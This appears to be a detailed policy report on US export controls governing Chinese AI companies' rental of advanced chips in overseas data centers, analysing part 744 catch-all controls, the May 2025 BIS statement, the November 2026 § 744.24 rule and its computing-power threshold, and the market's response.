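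People familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that if the company lost all access to overseas chips, the time between its major models could grow from six months to a year or more, and K4 would not appear until about mid-2027. Constantin reports that Z.ai has already missed its November target for GLM-5.5. One source attributed part of that delay to American developers' new safeguards against distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). Chinese models can therefore be late for reasons other than a shortage of chips.

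In July 2026, Chinese models trailed American ones by about three months on a widely used index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) put the longer-term gap at 2.9 months, though the Chinese model K3 was only about a month and a half behind.

Scaling01 prefers an index from Epoch AI that accounts for the difficulty of each test. On that index, K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind in July, and the longer trend put the gap at 6.1 months. Chinese models look better on the Artificial Analysis index partly because 58 percent of it is agent tasks and short programming problems, at which K3 is strong. K3 did much worse on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Both indexes leave out models that American companies have finished but not released, so the real gap is probably larger.

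A gap of a few months is small when the United States has roughly ten times as much AI computing power as China. One explanation is that followers can learn from the leaders' results, or from their models' answers, and skip many failed experiments. Denain and Wu found some support for this at MiniMax, which used a larger share of its research computing for final training runs than OpenAI did, but they found none at Z.ai. A small gap doesn't prove that chips are unimportant. If Moonshot's next model really came six months late and American progress continued at the same pace, a gap of three months could grow to nine.

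### What a renter gains and risks

By renting abroad, a Chinese company can use Blackwell chips without the risk of smuggling them in. At the $3.10 per chip-hour that Tencent's contracts imply, a training run the size of K2's would cost about $3.4 million, and one of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $115 million. Failed runs and experiments would add several times as much.

Renting restricted chips inside China appears to be far more expensive. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes financing documents for an August 2026 deal for 32 B300 servers in the western city of Qingyang. The price was about $2 million per server, which Bloomberg estimated was roughly 350 percent above the American rate. Moonshot says the documents are inaccurate and that it has no business relationship with the servers' owner. If each server has the usual eight chips,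 the deal covers 256 chips. They cannot have been used to train K3, which was released before the deal.

Renters have to find a large enough cluster that nobody else has reserved. Huang and Lin mention a Beijing technology company that took over a lease on 200 servers that a data center in Malaysia had meant for an American cloud company. Such openings are hard to plan around, which is a reason to book a cluster for years even though a training run takes only months. Renters also have to trust the provider with their data and unfinished models.

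The greatest risk of renting is losing access at short notice. Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwells in Indonesia in the week BIS announced its November rule, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At Tencent's price, that sum would have paid for about 5,500 chips for a year, enough to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in a little over nine months. Moonshot could have kept using chips in its own building, but it could not have bought them lawfully, so its alternatives to renting for its largest runs were smuggled Nvidia chips or slower Chinese ones.

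Moonshot has since looked for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. It wants the European chips mainly to serve users, but has also asked about training clusters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*.

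## Whether existing powers could already reach some rentals

Before November 2026, a Chinese company could generally rent controlled chips abroad, but not for every purpose. Part 744 of the EAR requires licenses based on how an item will be used or who will receive it. Lawyers call many of these requirements catch-all controls because they can cover a product that otherwise needs no license. Baker McKenzie mentions them as the exception to BIS's general practice of not regulating remote access.

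### Weapons, military intelligence and supercomputers

Counsel Stack's *Control Policy*, an online copy of part 744, lists sections on nuclear uses, rockets and drones, chemical and biological weapons, and nuclear propulsion for ships. An exporter needs a license if it knows that its product will be used for one of these purposes in a country the relevant section covers.

The military-intelligence control, § 744.22, works the same way. *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), covers any item subject to the EAR that the seller knows will go to a Chinese military-intelligence organization, or into weapons that support one. BIS presumes it should refuse a license for these items. The control applies only to intelligence and reconnaissance organizations of the armed forces, so it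 would not cover an army logistics school. For China, BIS names only the Intelligence Bureau of the Joint Staff Department, though it says the list is incomplete.

"Knowledge" in these rules does not require certainty. According to Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement*, it includes "an awareness of a high probability", and an exporter cannot escape it by refusing to look at the facts. But the high probability has to concern the forbidden use. A supplier that knows its chips will serve a Chinese company, and that some Chinese companies work for the military, does not yet know that this company will use the chips to design missiles.

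The Bureau of Industry and Security's supercomputer control, § 744.23 (*“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*), requires a license if the exporter knows that its chips or computers are for a supercomputer located in China, Macau or another embargoed country. The rule defines a supercomputer as a system that can perform 100 petaflops on 64-bit numbers, or 200 on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,200 cubic meters). Roughly 3,000 H100s would reach either threshold.

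The control covers a cluster of that size in Shanghai but not in Johor, even if every user of the Johor cluster is in Shanghai. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in October 2023 that computers connected over the internet across long distances do not form a supercomputer, so the tenant's office machines in Shanghai cannot turn the Johor cluster into a supercomputer in China. Section 744.23 mentions clouds outside China only as an example of the headquarters test, which depends on who owns the cloud, not who its customers are.

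Under all these controls, whoever exports, reexports or transfers the item is responsible for the license. For a new cluster in Johor, that is normally the server supplier.

### The limits on US persons

Section 744.6 can cover the rental itself because it applies even when nothing is shipped. It forbids US persons to support certain weapons programs or Chinese military intelligence without a license (*Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations). Support includes "any contract, service, or employment" that the person knows may assist or benefit either. Servicing and financing both count. A US person is an American citizen or permanent resident anywhere in the world, a company organized under US law, or anyone in the United States.

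An American cloud company that knew its customer was the Intelligence Bureau would therefore need a license to rent it chips, whether the chips were in Virginia or Osaka. A subsidiary that Alibaba had incorporated in the United States would need one too. BIS reviews license applications involving military intelligence with a presumption of denial, and it denies applications for support that would contribute materially to the weapons programs.

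Section 744.6 does not cover ordinary military customers. In December 2022 Congress let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) control what US persons do for foreign military, security and intelligence services in general. BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (July 2024) proposed using part of this power to extend § 744.6 to military end users, but as of August 2026 the section still covered only military intelligence.

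BIS can also extend § 744.6 by notifying US persons that an activity requires a license because it "could involve" forbidden support, even if they know of no weapons program. Since October 2022, it has used this power to require licenses for US persons to ship or service certain equipment for advanced chip factories in China, reasoning that the chips could help build weapons of mass destruction. One commenter on that rule noted that BIS had imposed no similar limit for supercomputing, and as of August 2026 the published text of § 744.6 contained no notice about cloud computing.

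| Control | What the person must know | Who needs the license | Effect on a rental in Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons sections, §§ 744.2 to 744.5 | The item will serve a listed weapons or naval nuclear use | Whoever ships or transfers the item | Can stop the supply of chips |
| Military intelligence, § 744.22 | The item will go to a military-intelligence user or use | Whoever ships or transfers the item | Can stop the supply of chips |
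| Supercomputers, § 744.23 | The item is for a supercomputer in China or another embargoed country | Whoever ships or transfers the item | None, because the machine is in Malaysia |
| US persons, § 744.6 | The service may assist a listed weapons program or military intelligence | The US person who gives the support | Can stop the rental if a US person takes part |

### The statement of 13 May 2025

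BIS applied these controls to AI training in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). It had determined that access to advanced chips for training has "the potential to enable" military-intelligence and mass-destruction uses in China and other embargoed countries. The statement describes three situations in which someone may need a license:

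- A supplier ships chips to a cloud provider, knowing that the provider will use them to train AI models for companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country.
- Someone transfers chips that a cloud provider already has, knowing that the new user will train models for such companies.
- A US person provides a service, knowing that it may assist such training.

The sentence that introduces these descriptions requires the person to know also that the model will serve a weapons-of-mass-destruction or military-intelligence purpose. Without that condition, the descriptions would seem to cover every Chinese company that trains a model on rented chips. A supplier that knows only that Tencent will train a chatbot does not meet it. BIS's finding about "potential" does not establish that knowledge, because potential use is a much lower standard than highly probable use.

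The second situation is the most legally interesting because the chips are already in the provider's racks. BIS does not say who the new user would be. It could be another operator that takes over the machines, which would add little to existing law. It could also be the tenant, in which case starting a rental would count as an in-country transfer even though the chips stay where they are. BIS called the statement an update to its advisory opinions, which had treated cloud computing as a service. This favors the broader reading, in which the tenant is the new user.

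Under the broader reading, a tenant would become the end user of the chips. Because the headquarters test also covers in-country transfers, a Malaysian provider would then need a license to rent to any Chinese company, whatever the company trained. BIS did not draw that conclusion in May 2025. In November 2026 it made assertions about the legal status of earlier rentals, and Morrison Foerster calls these assertions "significant but contestable".

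The statement covers training models but not running finished ones, and it created no new law. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* points out that BIS's May 2025 guidance is not regulation, although it increases how much BIS expects companies to find out about their customers.

Companies got more detail from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), issued the same day with 11 warning signs. Most concern smuggling:

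- The customer bought no advanced chips before October 2022, or bought far more afterwards.
- It gives a home address for a large order, shares an address with a blacklisted party, or uses a virtual office.
- It has almost no online presence, or its English website differs suspiciously from the version in another language.
- It will not say where the chips will go or where its parent company is headquartered.
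- The recipient is a business such as a freight forwarder or a bank that has no obvious use for so many chips.
- The buyer is in a country for which the chips already need a license.
- The data center cannot confirm that it has enough power, cooling or space.

The last warning sign for suppliers, which directly concerns rentals, is a cloud provider that does not or cannot affirm that its users are headquartered outside China. BIS also advises suppliers to check whether a new customer was founded after October 2022, as Megaspeed was, and to look more closely at data centers with more than 10 megawatts for such servers. That 10-megawatt threshold is roughly ten times the limit BIS set in November 2026.

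The guidance goes beyond what the law requires. BIS suggests that suppliers get a written assurance that a provider is not giving Chinese companies access for any training, though most such training needed no license. Datasection could not honestly have given that assurance if Tencent was training models in Osaka. But a supplier that asked further questions and was told that Tencent was training an ordinary commercial model could still lawfully have shipped the servers.

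### What Entity List status did

A Chinese company on the Entity List could generally still open a cloud account. The Bureau of Industry and Security tells exporters they need a license when a listed company is a party to an export, reexport or in-country transfer, for example as the purchaser or end user. A provider that lets the company log in sends it no hardware, though any connection software it supplies might need a license. The bureau's *Entity List FAQs* (2025) also notes that some listings cover every item subject to the EAR and others only some items.

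The list could matter more for a dedicated cluster. If a supplier ships servers to Johor knowing that a listed company has reserved all of them, BIS could argue that the company is the end user of that shipment. That argument is much harder to make for a shared cloud, where tenants change and the supplier may not know who will use the servers.

Foreign offices made the list easier to avoid. Before September 2025, a listed Chinese company's sales office in Malaysia was not automatically covered by the listing, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule*. The subsidiary rule issued that month covered such offices until the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended it in November. Even while in force, the rule applied to shipments of items, not to cloud accounts.

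The US government can ban cloud services to particular customers, but it has done so under sanctions law rather than export control law. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted certain business software for Russia, the Treasury Department imposed the related ban on cloud services under its sanctions powers, according to BIS guidance on the Russian controls. Treasury could in principle do the same to a Chinese AI company, but sanctioning the company would be a much more hostile act than requiring a license to rent it chips.

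### Conditions on a data center's license

License conditions can cover more rentals than the catch-all controls because they don't depend on a military purpose. When BIS licenses a shipment of chips to a data center, it can limit who may use them, require the operator to check its customers, and demand reports. An operator that then rents to a forbidden customer breaks the terms of the license, even if renting out computing power is not an export. BIS could write a condition that covers any Chinese company training any model.

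In the Federal Register in January 2026, BIS set a similar condition on H200 sales to China, requiring buyers to screen out barred remote users. Long before that, it had also restricted remote use of exported computers through the terms of a license exception.

BIS can impose conditions only if a shipment needs a license. Since late 2023, suppliers had needed one to send controlled chips to the United Arab Emirates, so BIS could set terms for a data center there. Suppliers generally did not need one to ship to non-Chinese buyers in Japan, Indonesia or Malaysia, where the largest known rentals were.

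BIS had two ways to create the missing requirement. It could add countries or uses by regulation, as it did in November 2026. Or it could notify a supplier under § 744.22 that particular shipments needed a license because of an "unacceptable risk" of military-intelligence use. The supplier would not have to know of any such use, but BIS would need some basis for seeing the risk. Unlike such a notice, a regulation can cover chips that a data center already has. The November 2026 rule requires a license for a data center to start using those chips to serve Chinese companies on a large scale, or to continue if it was already doing so before the rule.

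### Three cases under the earlier law

Suppose that in early 2026 a Malaysian provider with no Chinese parent rents 1,000 H100s in Johor to a customer in China.

If the customer is a private company that wants to train a shopping assistant, nobody needs a license, so the supplier may ship the servers even though it knows the customer is Chinese. If the supplier later learns that the company will adapt the model to design missiles, it needs a license for any further shipment to the cluster. The provider already has the first 1,000 chips, so it would need a license only if continuing the rental counted as a transfer.

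Whether existing powers reach a rental to a military institute depends on the institute's work. A supplier that knows the chips are for the Intelligence Bureau, or for an institute that designs missiles, needs a license and will almost certainly not get it. Those controls don't cover an institute that plans army supplies. The Bureau of Industry and Security has a separate control for ordinary military uses, *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*, but for China it covers only a special list of items. If the servers are already in Johor, the provider can probably rent them to the supply planners lawfully, even if it knows they work for the army.

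An American engineer at the data center is allowed to keep the cluster running for the shopping company. If she knows that the tenant is the Intelligence Bureau or a missile institute, she needs a license, because servicing the machines counts as support. Her Malaysian colleague can do the same work without a license. Section 744.6 does not prohibit the American engineer from helping the supply planners, though the State Department separately restricts Americans who help foreign forces with weapons.

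### Whether these powers made a new statute unnecessary

BIS had some power over almost everyone involved in a rental, which is the best argument against a new statute. It could set conditions on the supplier's shipments and use § 744.6 against American providers, including those with chips in Virginia. It could also threaten foreign providers, as in the May 2025 statement, which warns that a foreign company that trains models for Chinese parties may be added to the Entity List, even if it has broken no rule, when those models could support weapons or military intelligence. The new control on data centers that serve Chinese companies, § 744.24, is also in part 744 and needed no vote in Congress.

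BIS might have gone further by telling American cloud companies, in a notice like the one it used for chip factories, that renting a large cluster to any Chinese company "could involve" support for weapons programs and so required a license. The finding about AI training in the May 2025 statement would have been a natural basis for this. In 2024, CSET's *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule* recommended against new controls on American providers, partly because the headquarters test already covered what CSET considered the most worrying case, Chinese cloud companies' own data centers abroad.

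Supporters of a statute can answer that these powers had little effect on the rentals that took place. No public evidence links INF Tech's cluster in Jakarta, or the one ByteDance planned in Malaysia, to a purpose that part 744 forbids. INF Tech's chips arrived months after the May 2025 statement. In July 2026, Freshfields still advised that US controls do not generally prohibit such rentals.

BIS cites no enforcement case in the statement. When it put Megaspeed and Apex on the Entity List in November 2026, it gave the risk of diversion as its reason, not the training of a model for the military.

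A broad notice to American providers would also have been open to challenge. The 2018 act lets BIS control US persons' activities that relate to particular weapons or to foreign military, security and intelligence services. A shopping assistant has no connection to any of these unless officials assume that any large model may eventually help the military. BIS made a comparable assumption about chip factories, and the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic about two of its models also stretched a military-intelligence control. Cloud companies could reasonably prefer a law that defines what BIS may regulate.

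Senator McCormick's claim that BIS had no authority to require a license is wrong when an American provider knowingly serves Chinese military intelligence. The claim is most plausible when a Malaysian provider already has its chips, employs no Americans and rents to a Chinese shopping company. BIS can require a license for that rental only if it counts as an in-country transfer, which is the premise of the November 2026 rule.

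## What the November 2026 rule requires and what followed

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a license for the chips used in many overseas rentals, not for the cloud service itself. A supplier must apply before it sends chips to a data center that will serve Chinese companies on a large scale. An operator that already has the chips must apply before it starts such a service. BIS added this requirement to the EAR as a new section, § 744.24. Separately, it now requires licenses for most shipments of advanced chips to five countries, whoever will use them.

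The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes "Super Intelligence", or SI, where it used to write AI. In a footnote, it attributes the change to an executive order called *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. An "advanced SI semiconductor" is an advanced AI chip.

### Which shipments § 744.24 covers

A company needs a license under § 744.24 to export, reexport or transfer controlled chips if it knows they are going to a data center that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau, or to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The data center can be in Japan or Germany, because the rule depends on where the customers or their ultimate parents are headquartered. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) instead describes the rule as covering data centers in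 embargoed countries.

The license requirement applies even if the supplier doesn't know of any military purpose. This is the biggest difference from the May 2025 statement, which let a supplier lawfully equip a cluster in Johor for a Shanghai company training a shopping assistant. The supplier now needs a license if that cluster has 1,000 H100s. Unlike the 2025 statement, the new rule also covers running finished models.

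The requirement covers both direct and indirect access, so an operator can't avoid it by renting to a reseller that it knows will pass the capacity on to a Chinese company. Having a foreign manufacturer build the chips into its own servers doesn't avoid the requirement either. The EAR often exempt foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts, but Morrison Foerster explains that companies can't rely on that exemption here.

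The requirement applies to chips for the data center, regardless of which customer will use them. Suppose an operator in Osaka already rents 1,000 H100s to Tencent and orders 200 more for a Japanese bank. As the Bureau of Industry and Security describes the control, the supplier needs a license for the bank's chips because they are going to a data center that serves a Chinese company above the limit. This gives operators a reason to put their Chinese customers in a separate building, and Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider doing so.

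The rule counts the computing power of "linked data centers" together, so using separate buildings works only if they are not linked. The term covers sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. An operator that spreads a Chinese customer's training run over three of its own sites would probably have to add up their computing power. It is less clear what happens if the customer rents from three unrelated operators and connects the clusters itself, since each operator may see only its own part.

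The Bureau of Industry and Security made an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for an online shop or videos for a social media app, reasoning that they do not pose the same threat to national security. ByteDance could therefore rent a large cluster in Malaysia to choose videos for TikTok users without a license under § 744.24, though the same chips could also train a language model. The exception would not cover the AI research for which ByteDance reportedly wanted its 36,000 Blackwells.

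BIS will judge applications under § 744.24 case by case. This is more lenient than the presumption of denial it applies to direct sales of Blackwells to Chinese companies. Case-by-case review would let officials approve a rental on condition that the operator limits the rental's size or reports on its use, much as supporters of renting over selling have proposed. It would also let them refuse nearly every application.

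### How much computing power 12,000,000 TPP is

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,832, so the 758th chip takes a data center over the limit. Nvidia's newer Blackwell B200 can perform about 2,250 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 36,000, so an operator can provide up to 333 of them without a license under § 744.24. The Blackwell version in Nvidia's 72-chip racks is slightly faster, with a TPP of about 40,000. Four of these racks are just under the limit, and adding a fifth exceeds it.

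| Rental | Chips | TPP | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech in Jakarta | 2,304 Blackwells in 32 racks | About 92 million | 7.7 |
| Tencent in Osaka and Sydney | 15,000 Blackwells | At least 540 million | At least 45 |
| ByteDance in Malaysia, planned | 36,000 B200s | About 1.3 billion | 108 |

Tencent would be over the limit even if the chips in Osaka and Sydney were counted separately, because the 5,000 B200s that Datasection agreed to buy for Osaka alone come to 180 million TPP, 15 times the limit. The Southern University of Science and Technology rented a single server with eight A100s, about 0.33% of the limit.

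A cluster just under the limit, with 757 H100s running at 30 percent of their peak speed, could pre-train a model like Kimi K2 in about five months. A model like Kimi K3 would take 17 months even if it used no more training data than K2, and would be badly out of date by then. A company could therefore use such a cluster for experiments, fine-tuning and serving a modest number of users, but would find it hard to keep up with the leading models from a single site.

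TPP measures speed, not the amount of work. An operator that rents out 700 H100s for a year stays below the limit while providing about six million chip-hours, but one that rents out 800 for a single day exceeds it with 19,200. A limit in chip-hours would better match the size of a training run, but a supplier would find it harder to judge before shipping whether an operator would exceed it.

The rule's preamble, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explains the rule, is also not entirely clear about whose computing power to add up. It refers to computing power for "companies" in one place and for "an entity" in another. A data center where ten unrelated Chinese customers each rent 100 H100s would exceed the limit if BIS counted their use together, but not if it counted each customer separately. Counting them together fits better with the idea of a limit for a whole data center.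 Morrison Foerster names the limit and the way to add up computing power as key subjects for companies to comment on.

### New tenants and existing ones

Section 744.24 also applies after the chips have arrived. Suppose an operator in Osaka buys 2,000 H100s for Japanese customers and a year later rents 500 of them to a company in Shanghai. The operator needs no license for that rental. If the Shanghai company then wants 300 more, they would bring the total to 800, above the 758 limit for renting without a license, so the operator has to apply before it agrees. BIS treats this change of use as a transfer, even though no chip moves. Whoever makes the transfer must apply, whether that is the owner, the operator or someone else, even if they had no part in the original purchase.

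Data centers that were already above the limit before 19 November get 90 days, until 17 February 2027. They must obtain a license by then to continue, so a pending application may not be enough. Johnson reports that the 90 days apply to companies with pending or ongoing chip sales, but the Bureau of Industry and Security grants the period to data centers that already provide the computing power. Some shipments already in transit when the rule took effect have a separate 30-day grace period.

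An operator that misses the deadline will "face future export restrictions". This seems weaker than the rule for new tenants, since it puts the operator's next delivery at risk without declaring the existing rental illegal. An operator that needs no more chips might accept that risk, although BIS could also put it on the Entity List.

### Five countries with a separate requirement

A supplier now needs a license to send controlled chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese company will use them. The requirement also covers transfers within those countries. BIS chose the countries for their risk of diversion, so the requirement addresses smuggling more than rental. But it also affects rentals, because BIS can now examine almost every new cluster in the region where most of the large documented cases took place.

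The five-country requirement does not apply to chips for companies headquartered in the United States or their subsidiaries, as long as the supplier meets certain reporting duties. Microsoft can therefore equip a data center in Johor more easily than a Malaysian competitor can. But the exclusion covers only that requirement, so if Microsoft rents out more than 12,000,000 TPP in Johor to Chinese companies, its supplier still needs a license under § 744.24.

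The table below shows how the two requirements apply to a new shipment of 1,000 H100s that the operator will rent out for training AI models.

| Operator and place | Customers | License under § 744.24 | License under the five-country requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian company in Johor | Chinese | Yes | Yes |
| Malaysian company in Johor | Malaysian | No | Yes |
| American company in Johor | Chinese | Yes | No, with reporting |
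| American company in Johor | Malaysian | No | No, with reporting |
| Japanese company in Osaka | Chinese | Yes | No |
| American company in Virginia | Chinese | No | No |

The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the five after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The Bureau of Industry and Security also warns that governments that tolerate evasion of the rule could face consequences, including restrictions on their exports to the United States and a lower standing in the US export control system. This goes well beyond the usual threat to individual companies and may help explain why Southeast Asian governments have responded so politely.

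In other parts of the rule, which have less to do with rentals, BIS tightened the checks that chip factories must make on some foreign chip designers and removed the AI Diffusion Rule's unused provisions, including its control on model weights.

### Data centers inside the United States

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is inconsistent about whether § 744.24 covers American data centers. It refers to "overseas data centers" in the rule's summary, but to data centers "wherever located" a few pages later. The second phrase could suggest that BIS now controls rentals in the United States as well.

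The license requirement does not cover data centers in the United States, because it applies only to exports, reexports and in-country transfers. A supplier that delivers a server from California to Virginia does none of these. Neither does an operator that gives a new tenant access to the server there, since in-country transfers happen only in foreign countries. "Wherever located" can still mean that § 744.24 covers every foreign country, not only the five with their own requirement. The phrase might also matter if a company links a data center in Virginia to one in Johor, because its Chinese customers' use in Virginia could then count toward the limit for chips going to Johor.

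American cloud companies can therefore rent Blackwell chips located in the United States to most Chinese companies without a license. The older controls on weapons programs and military intelligence still apply. The Bureau of Industry and Security also describes the problem in its press release as one of data centers in third countries, so the omission of data centers in the United States appears deliberate.

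### Doubts about earlier rentals

Lawyers disagree with BIS more about what it implies for past rentals than about the new requirement. If starting a rental counts as a transfer, BIS could argue that operators had needed licenses under the headquarters test for years. On that view, Indosat might have broken the law when it gave INF Tech access to its cluster in Jakarta, although lawyers considered the arrangement legal at the time.

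Morrison Foerster considers BIS's view of the older law contestable and advises operators to review their enforcement risk. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes from the 2009 and 2014 advisory opinions that US export controls previously did not bar data centers from providing remote access to customers in restricted countries.

The wording of the rule supports the lawyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls § 744.24 a "new control" and a "logical extension of existing controls". BIS would hardly need to extend the controls if most of these rentals had already required a license. The 90 days allowed for existing services also suggest that BIS wants to bring operators into the licensing system rather than punish them for having operated outside it, though the deadline does not guarantee them immunity.

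In guidance of 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that they need licenses to supply Chinese-headquartered companies, but added that the guidance did not require bona fide data center operators who otherwise followed the EAR to stop using their chips. This gives operators a little more support, since they could cite it to show that they had acted in good faith. However, the passage is about using the chips and does not mention remote customers, so it doesn't settle whether renting to them was lawful.

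BIS's best argument is the warning about new users in its May 2025 statement, but the warning applied only to people who knew of a purpose involving military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. An operator that rented to an ordinary commercial developer has a strong defense, regardless of how BIS now defines a transfer.

### How the rule came about

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had been considering a rule on cloud access since at least 2023. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* cited two people familiar with the process who said the Commerce Department was finalizing such a rule. But when the rule came out, BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written it. Both accounts may be true if the other agencies took over or rewrote a draft that Commerce already had.

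The announcement followed a dispute inside the administration over Megaspeed. Rogelberg (2026), in *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed the Commerce Department for the delay. He said the Treasury, Defense and State departments all wanted to restrict the company, but only Commerce had the power to do so.

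Citing six unnamed senior sources, Caputo and Curi (2026) report in *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* that President Trump approved action against suspected chip diversion in May, in August and on 5 November, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and BIS head Jeffrey Kessler resisted each time. Lutnick reportedly warned that the measures would start a trade war with China. A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick and would not immediately comment on the other allegations. The dispute was about companies suspected of passing on chips, so it is only indirect evidence that Commerce also resisted a rule on lawful rentals.

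Tang reports that on the day of the announcement, Trump suggested Lutnick may have held back to protect relations with China, and said he understood both sides.

The week before the rule came out, Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to that controversy. The controversy probably explains the rule's timing better than its content. Officials are unlikely to have written all 132 pages in a week, and most of the rule would also affect companies that nobody accuses of smuggling, such as Datasection.

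Johnson reports that Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to issue the rule without first asking for comments. Companies and foreign governments therefore had three days' notice before it took effect.

### The market in November and December

Chinese companies rushed to reserve capacity abroad in early November, but this did not necessarily protect them, because the 90-day period applies only to data centers that were already providing the computing power. A customer that had booked chips for January would have to wait for its operator to get a license.

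The Indonesian deal that Moonshot dropped would have been about 16 times the limit if the $150 million covered one year. The company has looked for capacity in Europe, where the five-country requirement does not apply but § 744.24 does. To train a large model there, Moonshot would need an operator with a license or several unlinked clusters of fewer than 334 B200s each.

Nvidia's quota requires at least 51 percent of each cloud partner's business to be non-Chinese, while § 744.24 limits the number of chips a company can rent to Chinese customers without a license, so the two restrict different companies. A partner with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 to Chinese customers under the quota, but that is more than six times the number at which § 744.24 requires a license. A small operator in Japan that rented all 700 of its H100s to Chinese customers would be within the legal limit but break the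 quota.

The sellers that refuse to supply any neocloud with Chinese customers have good reason to be cautious. A seller can break the law by ignoring signs of who the end customers are, and it gains little from investigating a doubtful buyer when other buyers are waiting for the same chips. As a result, small Chinese customers, whom BIS left outside § 744.24, may also find it harder to rent chips.

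The rule also affects who can buy the thousands of B300s that Stan reported had come up for sale. A Malaysian operator that wants to sell its unused servers to another Malaysian company now needs a license, while a sale to an American company's data center in Malaysia can qualify for the exclusion. That gives the operator a reason besides demand to look for an American buyer or to keep the servers and rent them to American tenants.

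The 7 percent fall in B300 rents could reflect operators looking for new tenants, but one month's prices are weak evidence, and rents for any chip tend to fall as newer ones arrive. Some of the $12.58 billion of business that SemiAnalysis counted as delayed or canceled may still go ahead if BIS grants licenses.

These early figures mostly reflect new deals. Existing tenants can keep using the chips they rent until at least mid-February, so little of that capacity has come back onto the market. If BIS refuses many of the applications from these tenants' cloud operators, rents could fall much further in the spring.

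### What is still undecided

BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, about a month before existing services need their licenses. If it agrees with a complaint about the limit or about linked data centers, it would have to act quickly to help the operators of those services. Comments matter more than usual because the 2018 act also rules out most of the lawsuits companies normally use to challenge federal regulations.

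How strict the rule is will probably depend more on the first licensing decisions than on the comments. If BIS approves Datasection's contract with Tencent on condition that it gets regular reports, the rule will be a way to supervise rentals. If BIS refuses, or doesn't answer before 17 February, the rule will come close to a ban on large rentals outside the United States. BIS may have to decide while Beijing is threatening countermeasures and Congress is considering a broader law.

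BIS can change the rule at any time and has no deadline for issuing a final version. Its first chip controls, in October 2022, were also an interim final rule. BIS took a year to respond to the comments on them and tightened the controls when it did.

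## Whether providers can tell who their customers are

The November 2026 rule's control on data centers applies when a supplier knows its chips are going to a data center that serves companies headquartered in China on a large scale. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore requires chip exporters and data centers to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by people or companies in China or another embargoed country. These checks are broader than the control's test, which depends only on where a customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered. If a Chinese investor holds 10 percent of a Singapore startup, the provider is supposed to find out, even though that stake alone would not make a license necessary.

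### The parties between the chip and its user

In the simplest rental, one company owns the chips, runs them and signs a contract with the company that uses them. Rentals often involve more parties, and each usually knows only the ones it deals with directly.

| Party | Example | What it normally knows about the next party |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the chips | An investor that pays for servers and leaves others to run them | Who the operator is, but not always who rents from it |
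| Operator | Datasection in Osaka | Who signed the contract and how many chips they use |
| Reseller | The Chinese firms that sold AWS accounts to universities | Who its own customers are, which it may not tell the operator |
| Marketplace | A website that matches spare chips with customers | An account name, an email address and a means of payment |
| Account holder | Alibaba's subsidiary Apex | Which colleagues or customers log in |

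The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) reports that American cloud providers told the agency they had no common set of data to collect before opening an account, but normally required an email address and a payment method. Providers cannot learn from either one where a customer's parent company is headquartered.

The supplier needs the license for a new shipment, so it also needs to learn what the operator knows about its customers. A supplier that wants the sale has a reason not to ask whether the operator has a large Chinese tenant, and an operator that has one has a reason not to mention it. The law discourages this by treating awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it.

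### Chinese users behind intermediaries

In March 2023 the Financial Times reported that iFlytek was renting access to Nvidia's A100 chips and that SenseTime, a Chinese facial-recognition company, was buying restricted American components through intermediaries. Both companies had been on the Entity List since 2019. A listed company could generally still open a cloud account, so the iFlytek report is not evidence that anyone deceived a cloud provider. SenseTime's case involves purchases, so it shows only that intermediaries were available.

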